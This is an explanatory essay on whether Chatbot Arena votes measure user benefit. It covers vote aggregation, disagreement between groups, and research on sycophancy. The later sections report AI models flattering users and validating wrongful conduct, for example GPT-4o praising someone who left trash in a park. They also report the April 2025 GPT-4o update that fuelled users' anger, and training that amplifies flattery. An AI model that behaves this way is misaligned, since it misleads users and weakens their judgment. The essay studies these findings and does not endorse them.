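A vote is good evidence of benefit when the voter can see most of what matters or already knows what a good answer must contain. This is true of much ordinary use, such as making an email friendlier, naming a cat, summarizing a report the user wrote, or translating into the user's native language from another she reads well. It is also true of some factual questions. *Who Defines "Best"?* found 205 prompts asking how many r's are in "strawberry", and voters can check the answer by counting.

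Votes on code are good evidence about whatever the voter tried out, but much weaker evidence about security or whether another programmer can maintain the code next year. This matters for the overall ranking because about 30 percent of the prompts in the same data were about programming or related work.

Questions in the voter's own field should also produce better votes. Since November 2025, Arena has had a separate Expert ranking, based on the 5.5 percent of prompts that show the most specific and demanding reasoning. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes these as the hardest prompts from expert users. People who can write such a prompt probably know enough to catch many mistakes, though they may well be asking about a part of the field they don't know.

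Votes are weak evidence when people ask about something they don't understand and can't easily check, as patients and tenants often do. Arena publishes separate rankings for medicine and for law and government. A high rank in either shows that people with such questions found the answers clear and helpful. This matters because patients can't use correct advice they don't understand. But someone choosing a chatbot for medical questions would do better to look first at tests in which doctors checked the answers, then use the votes to choose among the models that did well.

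## Does one average speak for people who disagree?

Voters can disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose Model A gives brief answers and Model B explains every step. Using A instead of B gives 60 percent of voters a small convenience, worth 1 unit of benefit each. The other 40 percent need the explanations and lose 5 units each. If everyone votes for the model that is better for them, A wins 60 percent of the battles and finishes about 70 rating points ahead. But moving everyone from B to A lowers average welfare by 1.4 units, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4.

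This sum assumes that we can compare one person's benefit with another's, which some economists deny, and that the average is what counts. People who give priority to the worst off would object to A's win even more.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a more realistic case. A company trains a chatbot to help high school students apply to college, and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Most customers then have a little less to read, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

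### How the formula combines different tastes

The basic Bradley-Terry formula has no term for who is voting. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when voters want different things, the scores still rank the models by Borda count, or average win rate, if voters compare every pair of models equally often.

The fitted scores rank models in the same order as their total wins, whatever mixture of people cast the votes. A model with a higher score has a better predicted chance against any given opponent, so its predicted total is higher too, and fitting makes each model's predicted total equal its actual total.

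The result can be surprising. Suppose 55 voters rank three models A, B, C from best to worst, and 45 voters rank them B, C, A. These are the win rates:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.45 | | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | | 0.45 |

A beats both B and C head to head, but B ranks first because it beats C every time. The fitted scores put B about 92 points above A and predict that B will win 63 percent of their battles, but it wins only 45 percent. Without C, A would lead B by 35 points. An option that beats every other head to head is called a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the Borda count can fail to rank it first. Developers can also manipulate a ranking that depends on which other models are present, as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues demonstrate in *Leaderboard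 Hacking* (2026).

Still, B is a sensible winner here, because nobody ranks it last and 45 voters rank A last. If a first place is worth 2 units to a voter, a second place 1 and a last place 0, B provides 1.45 units on average and A 1.10. The Borda count always matches average welfare when each step up the ranking is worth the same amount to every voter.

Votes may not show which option gives people more welfare on average when the gaps between options are unequal. Suppose the 55 voters get 10 units of welfare from A, 1 from B and none from C, while the other 45 get 10 from B, 9 from C and none from A. A now provides 5.5 units on average and B only 5.05, but every vote is the same as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method based only on which options people chose can always recover the order of average welfare, even with unlimited votes.

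They also found conditions under which the ranking matches average welfare. Each voter's benefit from a model differs from the average benefit by some amount. It is enough for these differences to be independent from one model to the next and to follow the same distribution for every model, with mild restrictions on its shape. Roughly, people may disagree about every model, as long as no model is more divisive than the others. An answer about the Pell Grant breaks this condition, because it matters a great deal to some readers and hardly at all to the rest.

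The Borda count in effect replaces each person's benefit from a model with the model's percentile in that person's own ranking. This limits each voter's influence, which puts the low-income students at a disadvantage but prevents a small group with extreme demands from deciding the outcome. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to such a group could be dangerous, so adding up the strength of people's preferences isn't an obvious improvement, even if Arena could measure it.

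On Arena, the match with the Borda count is only approximate, because the weighting can't make up for pairs that have never met.

### How much benefit a ranking can lose

The voters in these examples always pick the model that is better for them. Real voters waver when they have little at stake, and their wavering reveals something about intensity. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, build this into their theory. Each voter gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each model and follows a personal Bradley-Terry formula:

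chance of picking A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (benefit from A − benefit from B)))

The constant β (beta) sets how reliably people vote for what is better for them. If β is 5, a voter with one unit at stake picks the better model 99 percent of the time, and a voter with a tenth of a unit at stake picks it 62 percent of the time.

A minority with strong preferences can win the vote when people with weak preferences choose inconsistently. In the opening example, suppose people with 1 unit at stake choose correctly 73 percent of the time and people with 5 units at stake do so 99 percent of the time. Many votes from people who slightly prefer model A then cancel each other out. A wins only 44 percent of its battles, so the vote favors B, which is better on average.

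It doesn't always work. Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by a voting rule's distortion. This is the average benefit of the best model divided by the average benefit of the model the rule picks, in the worst possible population. If each person votes once, every rule has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many models. This comes to about 2.5 if β is 5. The Borda count does worse than this minimum, but its distortion is never more than the minimum squared, or about 6.4.

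Suppose one user in five gets one unit from Model A and nothing from any other model, while everyone else gets nothing from A and a tenth of a unit from each of the others. With β at 5, A wins almost exactly half of its battles, because its few supporters nearly always vote for it and the other users prefer its rivals so slightly that they often vote for A anyway. A provides 0.20 units on average, 2.5 times the 0.08 its rivals each provide, but all the models look equally good in the votes.

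Gölz and colleagues apply these results to Chatbot Arena, treating each vote as coming from a random user with a random prompt. The bounds describe the worst possible population, so they don't show that Arena's top-ranked model gives people less than half of what they could have. The actual loss could be close to zero. To estimate β, researchers would need to know how much each voter had at stake, or at least have repeated votes from the same person on similar choices.

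The theory relies on the doubtful assumption that people vote more reliably when more is at stake. This seems true when they compare wedding speeches, but a patient who overlooks a missing warning about two medicines has a lot at stake and still votes almost at random, or for the nicer wording. The theory's upper limits on the loss don't apply to votes like that.

Gölz and colleagues also warn that the loss can be unlimited when models are paired unevenly in certain ways. Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its pairings are uneven. Its weighting should remove much of this danger, except for pairs of models that were never compared.

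The problem gets worse when developers train on the votes. They usually keep a trained chatbot close to the version they started from so that it doesn't lose other abilities. Under that limit, the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with β. Suppose most comparisons involve a type of answer that the limit rules out. The reward model will be accurate about that type, but it may rank the two types the chatbot can produce in the wrong order, so that training favors the worse one. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by training a chatbot to match or beat every other version within the limit in pairwise comparisons. Its distortion stays at the minimum possible for any rule.

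### Groups with nothing near the top

People choosing a chatbot may try the top few models on a leaderboard and keep the one they like. If everyone can find a model they like among those few, ranking by an average is less of a problem. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) show in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that pairwise votes can't guarantee that everyone will find one.

One paper compares two invented electorates choosing among six models, A to F. In the first, 60 percent of voters rank the models from A to F and 40 percent rank them in the opposite order. The second has ten equal groups with more varied tastes. In both, the model that comes earlier in the alphabet wins every pairing by 60 to 40, so Bradley-Terry ranks them from A to F both times. Everyone in the varied electorate has a favorite among the top three, but for 40 percent of the divided electorate, the top three are the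 models they like least.

One proposed standard is local stability. A top-k list meets it if, for every model left off the list, at most 1/k of voters prefer that model to everything on the list. The top three fail in the divided electorate because 40 percent of voters prefer F to all of them, which is more than the one-third limit.

Their alternative method builds the list in rounds, and each round searches for models that suit voters left unsatisfied by the earlier picks. It requires asking each voter several questions and choosing the pairs based on earlier answers, so Arena couldn't simply apply it to its existing votes. The mathematical guarantee is also loose. For a full ranking, it allows the share of dissatisfied voters to be at least 64 times the standard's limit, so it rules out nothing for a top ten.

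The method did much better in a simulation based on Arena votes from 2025. Haghtalab and colleagues took the 20 highest-ranked models and the 20 largest prompt categories, and simulated voters whose rankings clustered around each category's ranking. The method's lists met the standard at every length. The Bradley-Terry ranking failed it for the top four and top five when the clusters were tight, for only the top five when they were looser, and never when they were very loose. The researchers chose how tight to make the clusters, so the simulation shows that Arena's ranking could leave out large groups, but not that it does. Each cluster also represents a type of prompt rather than a group of people, and the same person can ask for both code and poems.

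Some evidence suggests that Arena's voters are less divided than the two opposing camps. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C equally often, A should beat C 69 percent of the time under the product rule. With the two camps, A beats C only 60 percent of the time. Bakshi and colleagues found that real votes on unrelated models follow the rule almost exactly, which is hard to reconcile with two large camps holding fixed and opposite rankings. But this doesn't show that voters agree, because the rule can hold perfectly even if every voter has a different fixed ranking, as long as tastes are scattered in the right way rather than grouped into camps.

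### Other ways to count

Gölz and colleagues favor a rule called maximal lotteries, which gives each model a probability instead of a score. The probabilities are set so that a model drawn using them has at least an even chance against any opponent. If one model beats all the others head to head, it gets a probability of 1, so the rule picks A in the example with 55 and 45 voters, with or without C. Adding copies of a model only splits that model's probability between it and the copies.

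The rule also has the lowest distortion possible under Gölz and colleagues' assumptions. But it can't recover information that the votes lack. In the opening example, if everyone votes reliably, a maximal lottery gives all the probability to the brief model, which the current ranking also puts first.

Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, point out that the rule can also favor a model that does well overall but badly with some group. Their robust lottery chooses probabilities that maximize the win rate in the group it serves worst. When they divided Arena's votes into four groups by the language of the prompt, the ordinary lottery put all the probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery spread it over that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes they had left out of the calculation, the robust lottery did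 better in the worst-served groups and slightly worse in the best-served ones.

A lottery suits a company that can offer its customers several models. It's less useful to someone who wants to know which model is best, because it produces a set of good models rather than a ranking. Somebody also has to decide which groups count. Khalaf and colleagues used language because they had no other way to tell voters apart in the Arena data.

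A more modest option is to keep the average and report the disagreement alongside it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained on only one kind of judgment, the answers accounted for 77 to 89 percent of the variation in scores. This fell to 53 percent when they mixed the two kinds without labeling which standard each rater had used. The method detected the conflict without those labels, so a similar method might work on anonymous votes.

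### How much people disagree

The best demographic data come from HUMAINE, a leaderboard run by Prolific, a company that recruits paid participants for research. Prolific has a commercial interest in showing that carefully recruited samples matter, but it released its data. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, recruited from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant chose a topic and exchanged at least three messages with two anonymous models at once. The researchers weighted the results to match the census.

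Age divided people most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, out of 28. The difference was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

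These differences are noticeable, but the rankings are far from opposite. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6 percent probability of being the best, and older people in both countries also put it first. Some of the movement is probably noise, since many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores and could easily swap places. But the same noise should affect all three comparisons, so the larger figure for age probably reflects a real difference. Participants also rated trust, ethics and safety separately, and 65 percent of those judgments were ties, compared with 10 percent when they chose an overall winner. A free conversation on an everyday topic apparently gives people little evidence for judging safety.

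Two other projects collected data for studying disagreement. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers from many countries, including samples that match the British and American censuses, and linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. It focused on controversial and value-laden topics, so its participants probably disagree more than people do about everyday requests. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset and argued that the usual ways of collecting votes can't capture some preferences. For example, if both answers recommend the same kind of career, a voter who wanted a different kind can't express that by choosing between them.

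*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claims about disagreement on Arena itself. The researchers analyzed 89,193 decisive votes on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages. By their count, 72 percent of these votes cancelled out against opposite votes on the same pair of models (the abstract gives nearly two thirds). They also fitted separate rankings for hundreds of groups defined by language and type of task. They counted a vote as covered if a ranking had given the winner a high enough chance of winning. Five of the rankings together covered over 96 percent of the votes, while the overall ranking covered 21 percent. They conclude that voters form coherent groups with conflicting preferences.

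A high share of cancelled votes is weaker evidence that voters have different tastes than it may seem. If Model A wins 64 of 100 votes against Model B, the 36 votes for B cancel 36 of the votes for A, so 72 percent of the votes cancel. The same would happen if all voters had identical tastes and A wrote the better answer to 64 percent of prompts.

The coverage figure has a similar problem, because each vote counts toward whichever ranking fits it best. Any ranking with widely spaced scores, paired with its exact reverse, would cover every vote even if people had voted by tossing coins, because in each battle one of the two places the winner higher. Some group rankings also rest on as few as 50 votes, fewer than the number of models, and the researchers tested the rankings on the same votes they had used to fit them. They found that language groups produced sharper rankings than random groups,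 but this is convincing only if the random groups were equally small. They also misread Arena's scale, giving a model with a 50-point lead a 53 percent chance of winning when the formula gives 57.

Khalaf and colleagues provide better evidence that language matters, since their gains for the worst-served groups held up on new votes. They also looked for pairs of models that different language groups ranked in opposite orders. For the five most disputed pairs, two groups drawn at random (with larger groups more likely to be drawn) disagreed about the winner 42 to 47 percent of the time. These five are the most extreme of many pairs, so typical disagreement must be lower. In one example, English speakers preferred Claude Opus 4 Thinking to Gemini 2.0 Flash by much more than people writing in other languages did.

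But rankings may also differ between languages because a model's answers are better in one language than another. If a model writes worse Polish than English, Polish and English speakers could rank it differently even if they want exactly the same things from a chatbot.

### Who votes on Arena

We know little about who Arena's voters are. The 2025 data that most of these studies used contain no voter labels. The older log from 2023 and 2024 identifies voters only by network address and doesn't include their age, occupation or income. Researchers therefore can't weight Arena's votes to match a population, which Petrova and colleagues did with theirs.

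About 30 percent of Arena's prompts are programming questions, which *Who Defines "Best"?* takes as a sign that Arena attracts unusually many software developers and people who work with AI. In HUMAINE, where people also chose their own topics, technical assistance made up 2.4 percent of conversations, and health was the most common subject, at 12.9 percent. The studies used different categories, and HUMAINE's participants, who were paid for a 15-minute conversation, may not have asked what they would ask at home. Even so, a gap this large suggests that Arena's visitors ask quite different questions from the general public.

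This doesn't necessarily make the ranking wrong for everyone else. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the HUMAINE winner, also came first when Moondra and colleagues ranked the models by Arena's votes from April to July 2025. Grok 3 and Grok 4 did well in both. But DeepSeek V3, which came second in HUMAINE, and Magistral Medium, which was in the group just behind it, both missed the top ten in the Arena votes. The two leaderboards tested different sets of models in different ways, so the makeup of the crowd is only one possible reason for these differences. Arena's crowd and a more representative one seem to agree on some of the strongest models but can disagree by many places about others.

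### Separate rankings for languages and topics

Arena's defenders can reply that nobody has to use the overall average. The site publishes separate rankings for different languages and kinds of task, so a Polish novelist can look up which models do well in Polish or in creative writing. Haghtalab and colleagues describe Prompt-to-Leaderboard, which goes further and estimates a ranking for each prompt. *Who Defines "Best"?* presents a tool that lets people choose which kinds of prompts matter to them and see how the ranking changes. In a trial, ten practitioners used it to look beyond the overall ranking and weigh their own needs.

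This is a good answer when people disagree because they ask different questions. If models write some languages better than others, a ranking for each language gives users what they need. Similarly, the excess of programming questions hardly matters to someone who looks only at the ranking for writing.

Smaller rankings need enough votes, however. A language with 1 percent of the votes gets confidence intervals about ten times as wide as those of the full ranking. Moondra and colleagues give an example from Italian creative writing, where voters preferred Llama 4 Maverick to GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 to an experimental Amazon model. Nobody had compared either of the first two models with either of the others, but the fit still placed all four in one order. Arena's rank spreads can show readers this kind of uncertainty, and more votes would reduce it.

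More votes won't help with disagreements between people who ask the same question in the same language. A 25-year-old and a 60-year-old may want different kinds of answers about their health, and a medical ranking averages their votes just as the overall ranking does. Narrower categories also don't record how much a choice matters to each voter. In a separate ranking for college advice, the chatbot that leaves out the Pell Grant could still come first if most voters are students who don't need one.

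## Do votes reward flattery?

Voters' differing preferences partly cancel out, but nearly all voters may want to hear that they are right, and a preference that widely shared doesn't cancel out. Researchers use the word sycophancy for a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users more than the facts or the users' own good justify. Arena's voters may be especially easily swayed by it because they vote on answers that can flatter them.

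### Agreement, praise and validation

A chatbot can be sycophantic about facts, a user's work or a user's conduct. It may tell a man that Sydney is the capital of Australia because he seems to think so. It may call a dull poem moving because the user wrote it. Or it may tell the woman who quarrelled with her friend that she was right to end the friendship.

Anyone can look up the capital of Australia, and other readers can judge the poem. When a chatbot validates someone's conduct, its answer is much harder to check, because it has heard only one side. It can even flatter a user while disagreeing with her, as when the woman writes that she may have acted badly and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her.

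A chatbot should agree when the user's claim is true, respect a preference that is the user's own business, and acknowledge an experience that calls for sympathy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count agreement as sycophantic only when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. If all agreement counted, a chatbot that contradicted everybody would be rated the least sycophantic.

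### Validation in personal conflicts

The best-known experiments on validation involve quarrels much like the one over the dinner joke. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. The models included GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama.

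The researchers used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In one example reproduced by The Decoder, someone had hung their trash on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply said that visitors to such parks should take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

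On the requests for advice, humans approved of the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' average rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models approved in 51 percent of the Reddit cases and of 47 percent of the harmful acts. The paper's main finding is that models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. That figure matches the average of 48, 51 and 47, so it seems to be a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. The figure was 50 percent in the October 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues.

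These rates leave out answers that took no clear side. For the typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice explicitly approved or disapproved. The approval rate of nearly nine in ten shows a clear lean toward approval among those answers, but it does not apply to everything users asked about.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit readers had blamed for a conflict, and read an answer that either approved or disapproved of that person's behavior. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives in eight rounds of live chat with a chatbot built to either approve or disapprove of their behavior. The table gives the estimated effect of the approving version, in points on seven-point scales.

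| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" adviser | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

In the live chats, the approving chatbot made people feel 25 percent more in the right and 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. People also said they were 13 percent more likely to return to the approving chatbot, and they trusted it more. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those whose chatbot had disapproved apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those whose chatbot had approved. Neither warm wording nor telling people that the advice came from an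 AI changed the effect on their judgments.

This is good evidence that people can rate an answer highly even though it makes them less willing to mend a relationship, but weaker evidence that the approving answers were bad for them. In the imagined conflicts, the extra confidence was probably a mistake, since outside readers had blamed the character. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, so some people who became more convinced they were right may have been correct. The researchers also had no neutral version for comparison, partly because people often took neutral answers as approval. The results therefore show the difference between approving and disapproving answers, which is larger than the difference between two ordinary chatbots.

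Each participant used only one chatbot, so none of them voted between two, but their ratings can be roughly converted into votes. The margin of error in the live chats suggests that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the approving chatbot would be higher than one of the disapproving chatbot about 59 percent of the time. On Arena, that would be a lead of about 60 points, more than twice the gap between first and tenth place. However, few developers would release a chatbot that disapproves of its users as consistently as the one in the experiment.

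### When more flattery stops helping

Two other experiments suggest that the reward for flattery levels off at about the amount that ordinary chatbots already provide. If so, developers could not keep climbing the ranking by adding more.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, made four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement, told another to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic, and left the fourth in its default state. All four scored 53 or 54 percent on a general knowledge test. In a further test, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer to each question. The objective version ended with the right answer 82 percent of the time, the default 60 percent, the mildly sycophantic one 45 percent and the strongly sycophantic one 9 percent.

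Next, 200 people used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day workweek should become standard. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the default for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two flattering versions did no better than the default. Opinions changed in about 37 percent of discussions, with no clear difference between versions. People's confidence in their opinion fell in 14 percent of discussions with the objective version and 4 percent of those with the default. Losing confidence may be reasonable after discussing a contested question, but people may not enjoy it.

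In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbors, and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. People with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, while those with the mildly flattering version added 7. But an AI grader found no difference in the quality of the final emails, so the flattering feedback did no detectable harm, at least on short and fairly easy emails.

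People liked the more accurate version less, but Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so nobody in the study chose a wrong answer over a right one. Their instructions changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the objective version's bluntness, which a more tactful version could avoid. With about 50 people per version in the policy discussions, the study could also have missed a small increase in approval from extra flattery.

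A much larger experiment suggests the same thing. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 Americans each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to invest money. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

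The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 percent of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet compared with deciding alone, talking to it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had predicted that it would push them apart. This probably happened because people learned something from the chatbot and discounted its support. On tasks with a correct answer, talking to it made their decisions slightly more accurate.

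In conversations with the more sycophantic chatbot, 77 percent of the arguments supported the user. People then decided much as they would have alone, so the extra flattery removed the benefit of the advice. They also rated this chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again. These differences are tiny, but they go against the idea that users reward ever more flattery.

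Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance showed no upward trend after 2024.

These results are consistent with the findings on personal conflicts. Unlike someone who has hurt a friend, a person deciding how to split $3 has little reason to feel accused when a chatbot argues for the other side. The studies also made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with both no advice and a more flattering chatbot. Together, the experiments suggest that people rate a chatbot lower when it openly disagrees with them but not much higher when it flatters them more than usual. If Arena's voters behave the same way, differences in flattery do little to separate the leading models,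 but a developer who makes a model more candid risks losing votes.

### Evidence from preference data

Researchers can also look for flattery directly in preference data. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowd workers for the AI company Anthropic had picked the more helpful answer. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of winning when the other features were equal.

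No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote answers that either corrected them or flattered the user by agreeing as persuasively as possible. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the flattering answer higher than a bare correction 95 percent of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still won 45 percent of the time. Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. This suggests that a chatbot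 can correct people without losing their approval if it explains the correction well.

Arena's voters judge replies to their own beliefs, unlike the crowd workers, who did not hold the misconceptions themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, examined Arena's votes and two other datasets, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. They kept conversations in which the user made a claim, including 12,759 from Arena. They used a language model to judge whether each claim was valid and to rate how far each answer agreed with the claim, from strong challenge to explicit validation. On a test set, the model's judgments of whether an answer was sycophantic matched human raters' judgments 92 percent of the time.

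In Arena's data, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one 28.4 percent of the time and less agreeable 19.8 percent of the time, a margin of 8.6 points. In the other 51.8 percent, the two were equally agreeable. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in the other datasets too. The table gives the margins, in percentage points, for all claims and for four narrower groups.

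| User's claim | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +11.5 | +15.1 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Voters are right to favor an answer because it confirms something true. This conclusion fits HH-RLHF well, but it is too reassuring about Arena, where the largest margin in the table is for invalid claims about morals or relationships, a situation close to the one in the conflict experiments. Arena's margin also rose from 7.8 points when the stakes for the user were low to 16.3 when they were high. The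 figure for invalid moral claims could be off by ten points or more if it rests on few conversations, since the researchers' minimum for reporting a group was about 100.

These margins have only a small effect on ratings. When two answers in Arena's data differed in how agreeable they were, the more agreeable one won about 59 percent of the time. Suppose a quarter of all battles between two models involve a claim by the user, the answers differ in agreeableness in half of those, and the same model is always the more agreeable. If the models are otherwise equal, the agreeable one will win about 51 percent of all their battles, a lead of about 7 rating points. That could move a model several places in the current top ten, but it couldn't lift a weak model to the top. The true reward for flattery may be even smaller, since part of the 59 percent comes from agreement that was correct and from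 other ways the agreeable answers were better.

Other evidence suggests that Arena's ranking as a whole doesn't favor the worst flatterers. In *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad, and kept the questions on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80 percent of the time. They then asked again, with the user stating the opposite preference but giving no argument for it. The models changed their verdicts in 5 to 56 percent of cases. Among the 12 models with Arena scores, those with higher scores changed their verdicts less often.

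This probably happens because more capable models write better answers and hold their positions more firmly. The comparison includes small, older models such as Mistral-7B, which switched positions the most, so we can't use it to judge whether flattery helps one leading model beat another. It shows only that a modest reward for flattery hasn't outweighed everything else voters care about.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

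A chatbot can become too eager to please when a company relies on users' approval to train and test it, as OpenAI has described. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

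OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

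Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. In these tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, and the results suggested that people liked the update. Its standard evaluations also looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt "slightly off". Most of their concerns were about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the users' approval and the testers' concerns, and it released the update.

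By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

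The favorable A/B test clearly shows that users' immediate approval can miss a serious fault. But OpenAI published no figures from the test, so we can't tell how strongly users preferred the flattering version, or whether they preferred it because of the flattery. The company also monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days after release, so feedback may have helped reveal the problem as well as cause it.

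### How training can enlarge a small bias

A slight preference for flattery has a limited effect on a ranking, because in many battles the user makes no claim or the two answers agree with it equally. Training a chatbot on the same votes can change its behavior much more. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain why in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

Suppose a user believes something false, and a chatbot can either agree or correct him. Training with a reward model built from votes makes the better-liked kind of answer more common. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers get one reward and all corrections get another, their result is:

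odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × (odds that agreement wins the vote)^k

The number k measures how strongly the developer trains for reward. Suppose the chatbot agrees with the false belief 20 percent of the time before training, and agreement wins 55 percent of votes against correction. The odds of winning are then 55 to 45, or about 1.22. With the voters' preference fixed at 55 percent, the chatbot agrees 41 percent of the time after training if k is 5, 65 percent if k is 10, and 93 percent if k is 20.

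A developer can get a similar effect without further training by having the chatbot write several drafts and sending the user the one with the highest reward. If agreement always gets a slightly higher reward than correction, the user gets a correction only when every draft is a correction. If each of 16 drafts has a 20 percent chance of agreeing, the user gets agreement 97 percent of the time. The result is the same whether voters preferred agreement by 51 to 49 or by 90 to 10, because the reward model ranks agreement first in both cases.

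The same process reduces flattery when voters prefer corrections. If correction wins 55 percent of votes, a k of 10 reduces agreement with the false belief from 20 percent to about 3 percent. Real answers differ in many ways besides agreement, so a clear, well-argued correction can still get a higher reward than a flattering answer. Training also has little effect on questions where the chatbot almost never agreed with the false belief before training, because there are few flattering answers to reinforce.

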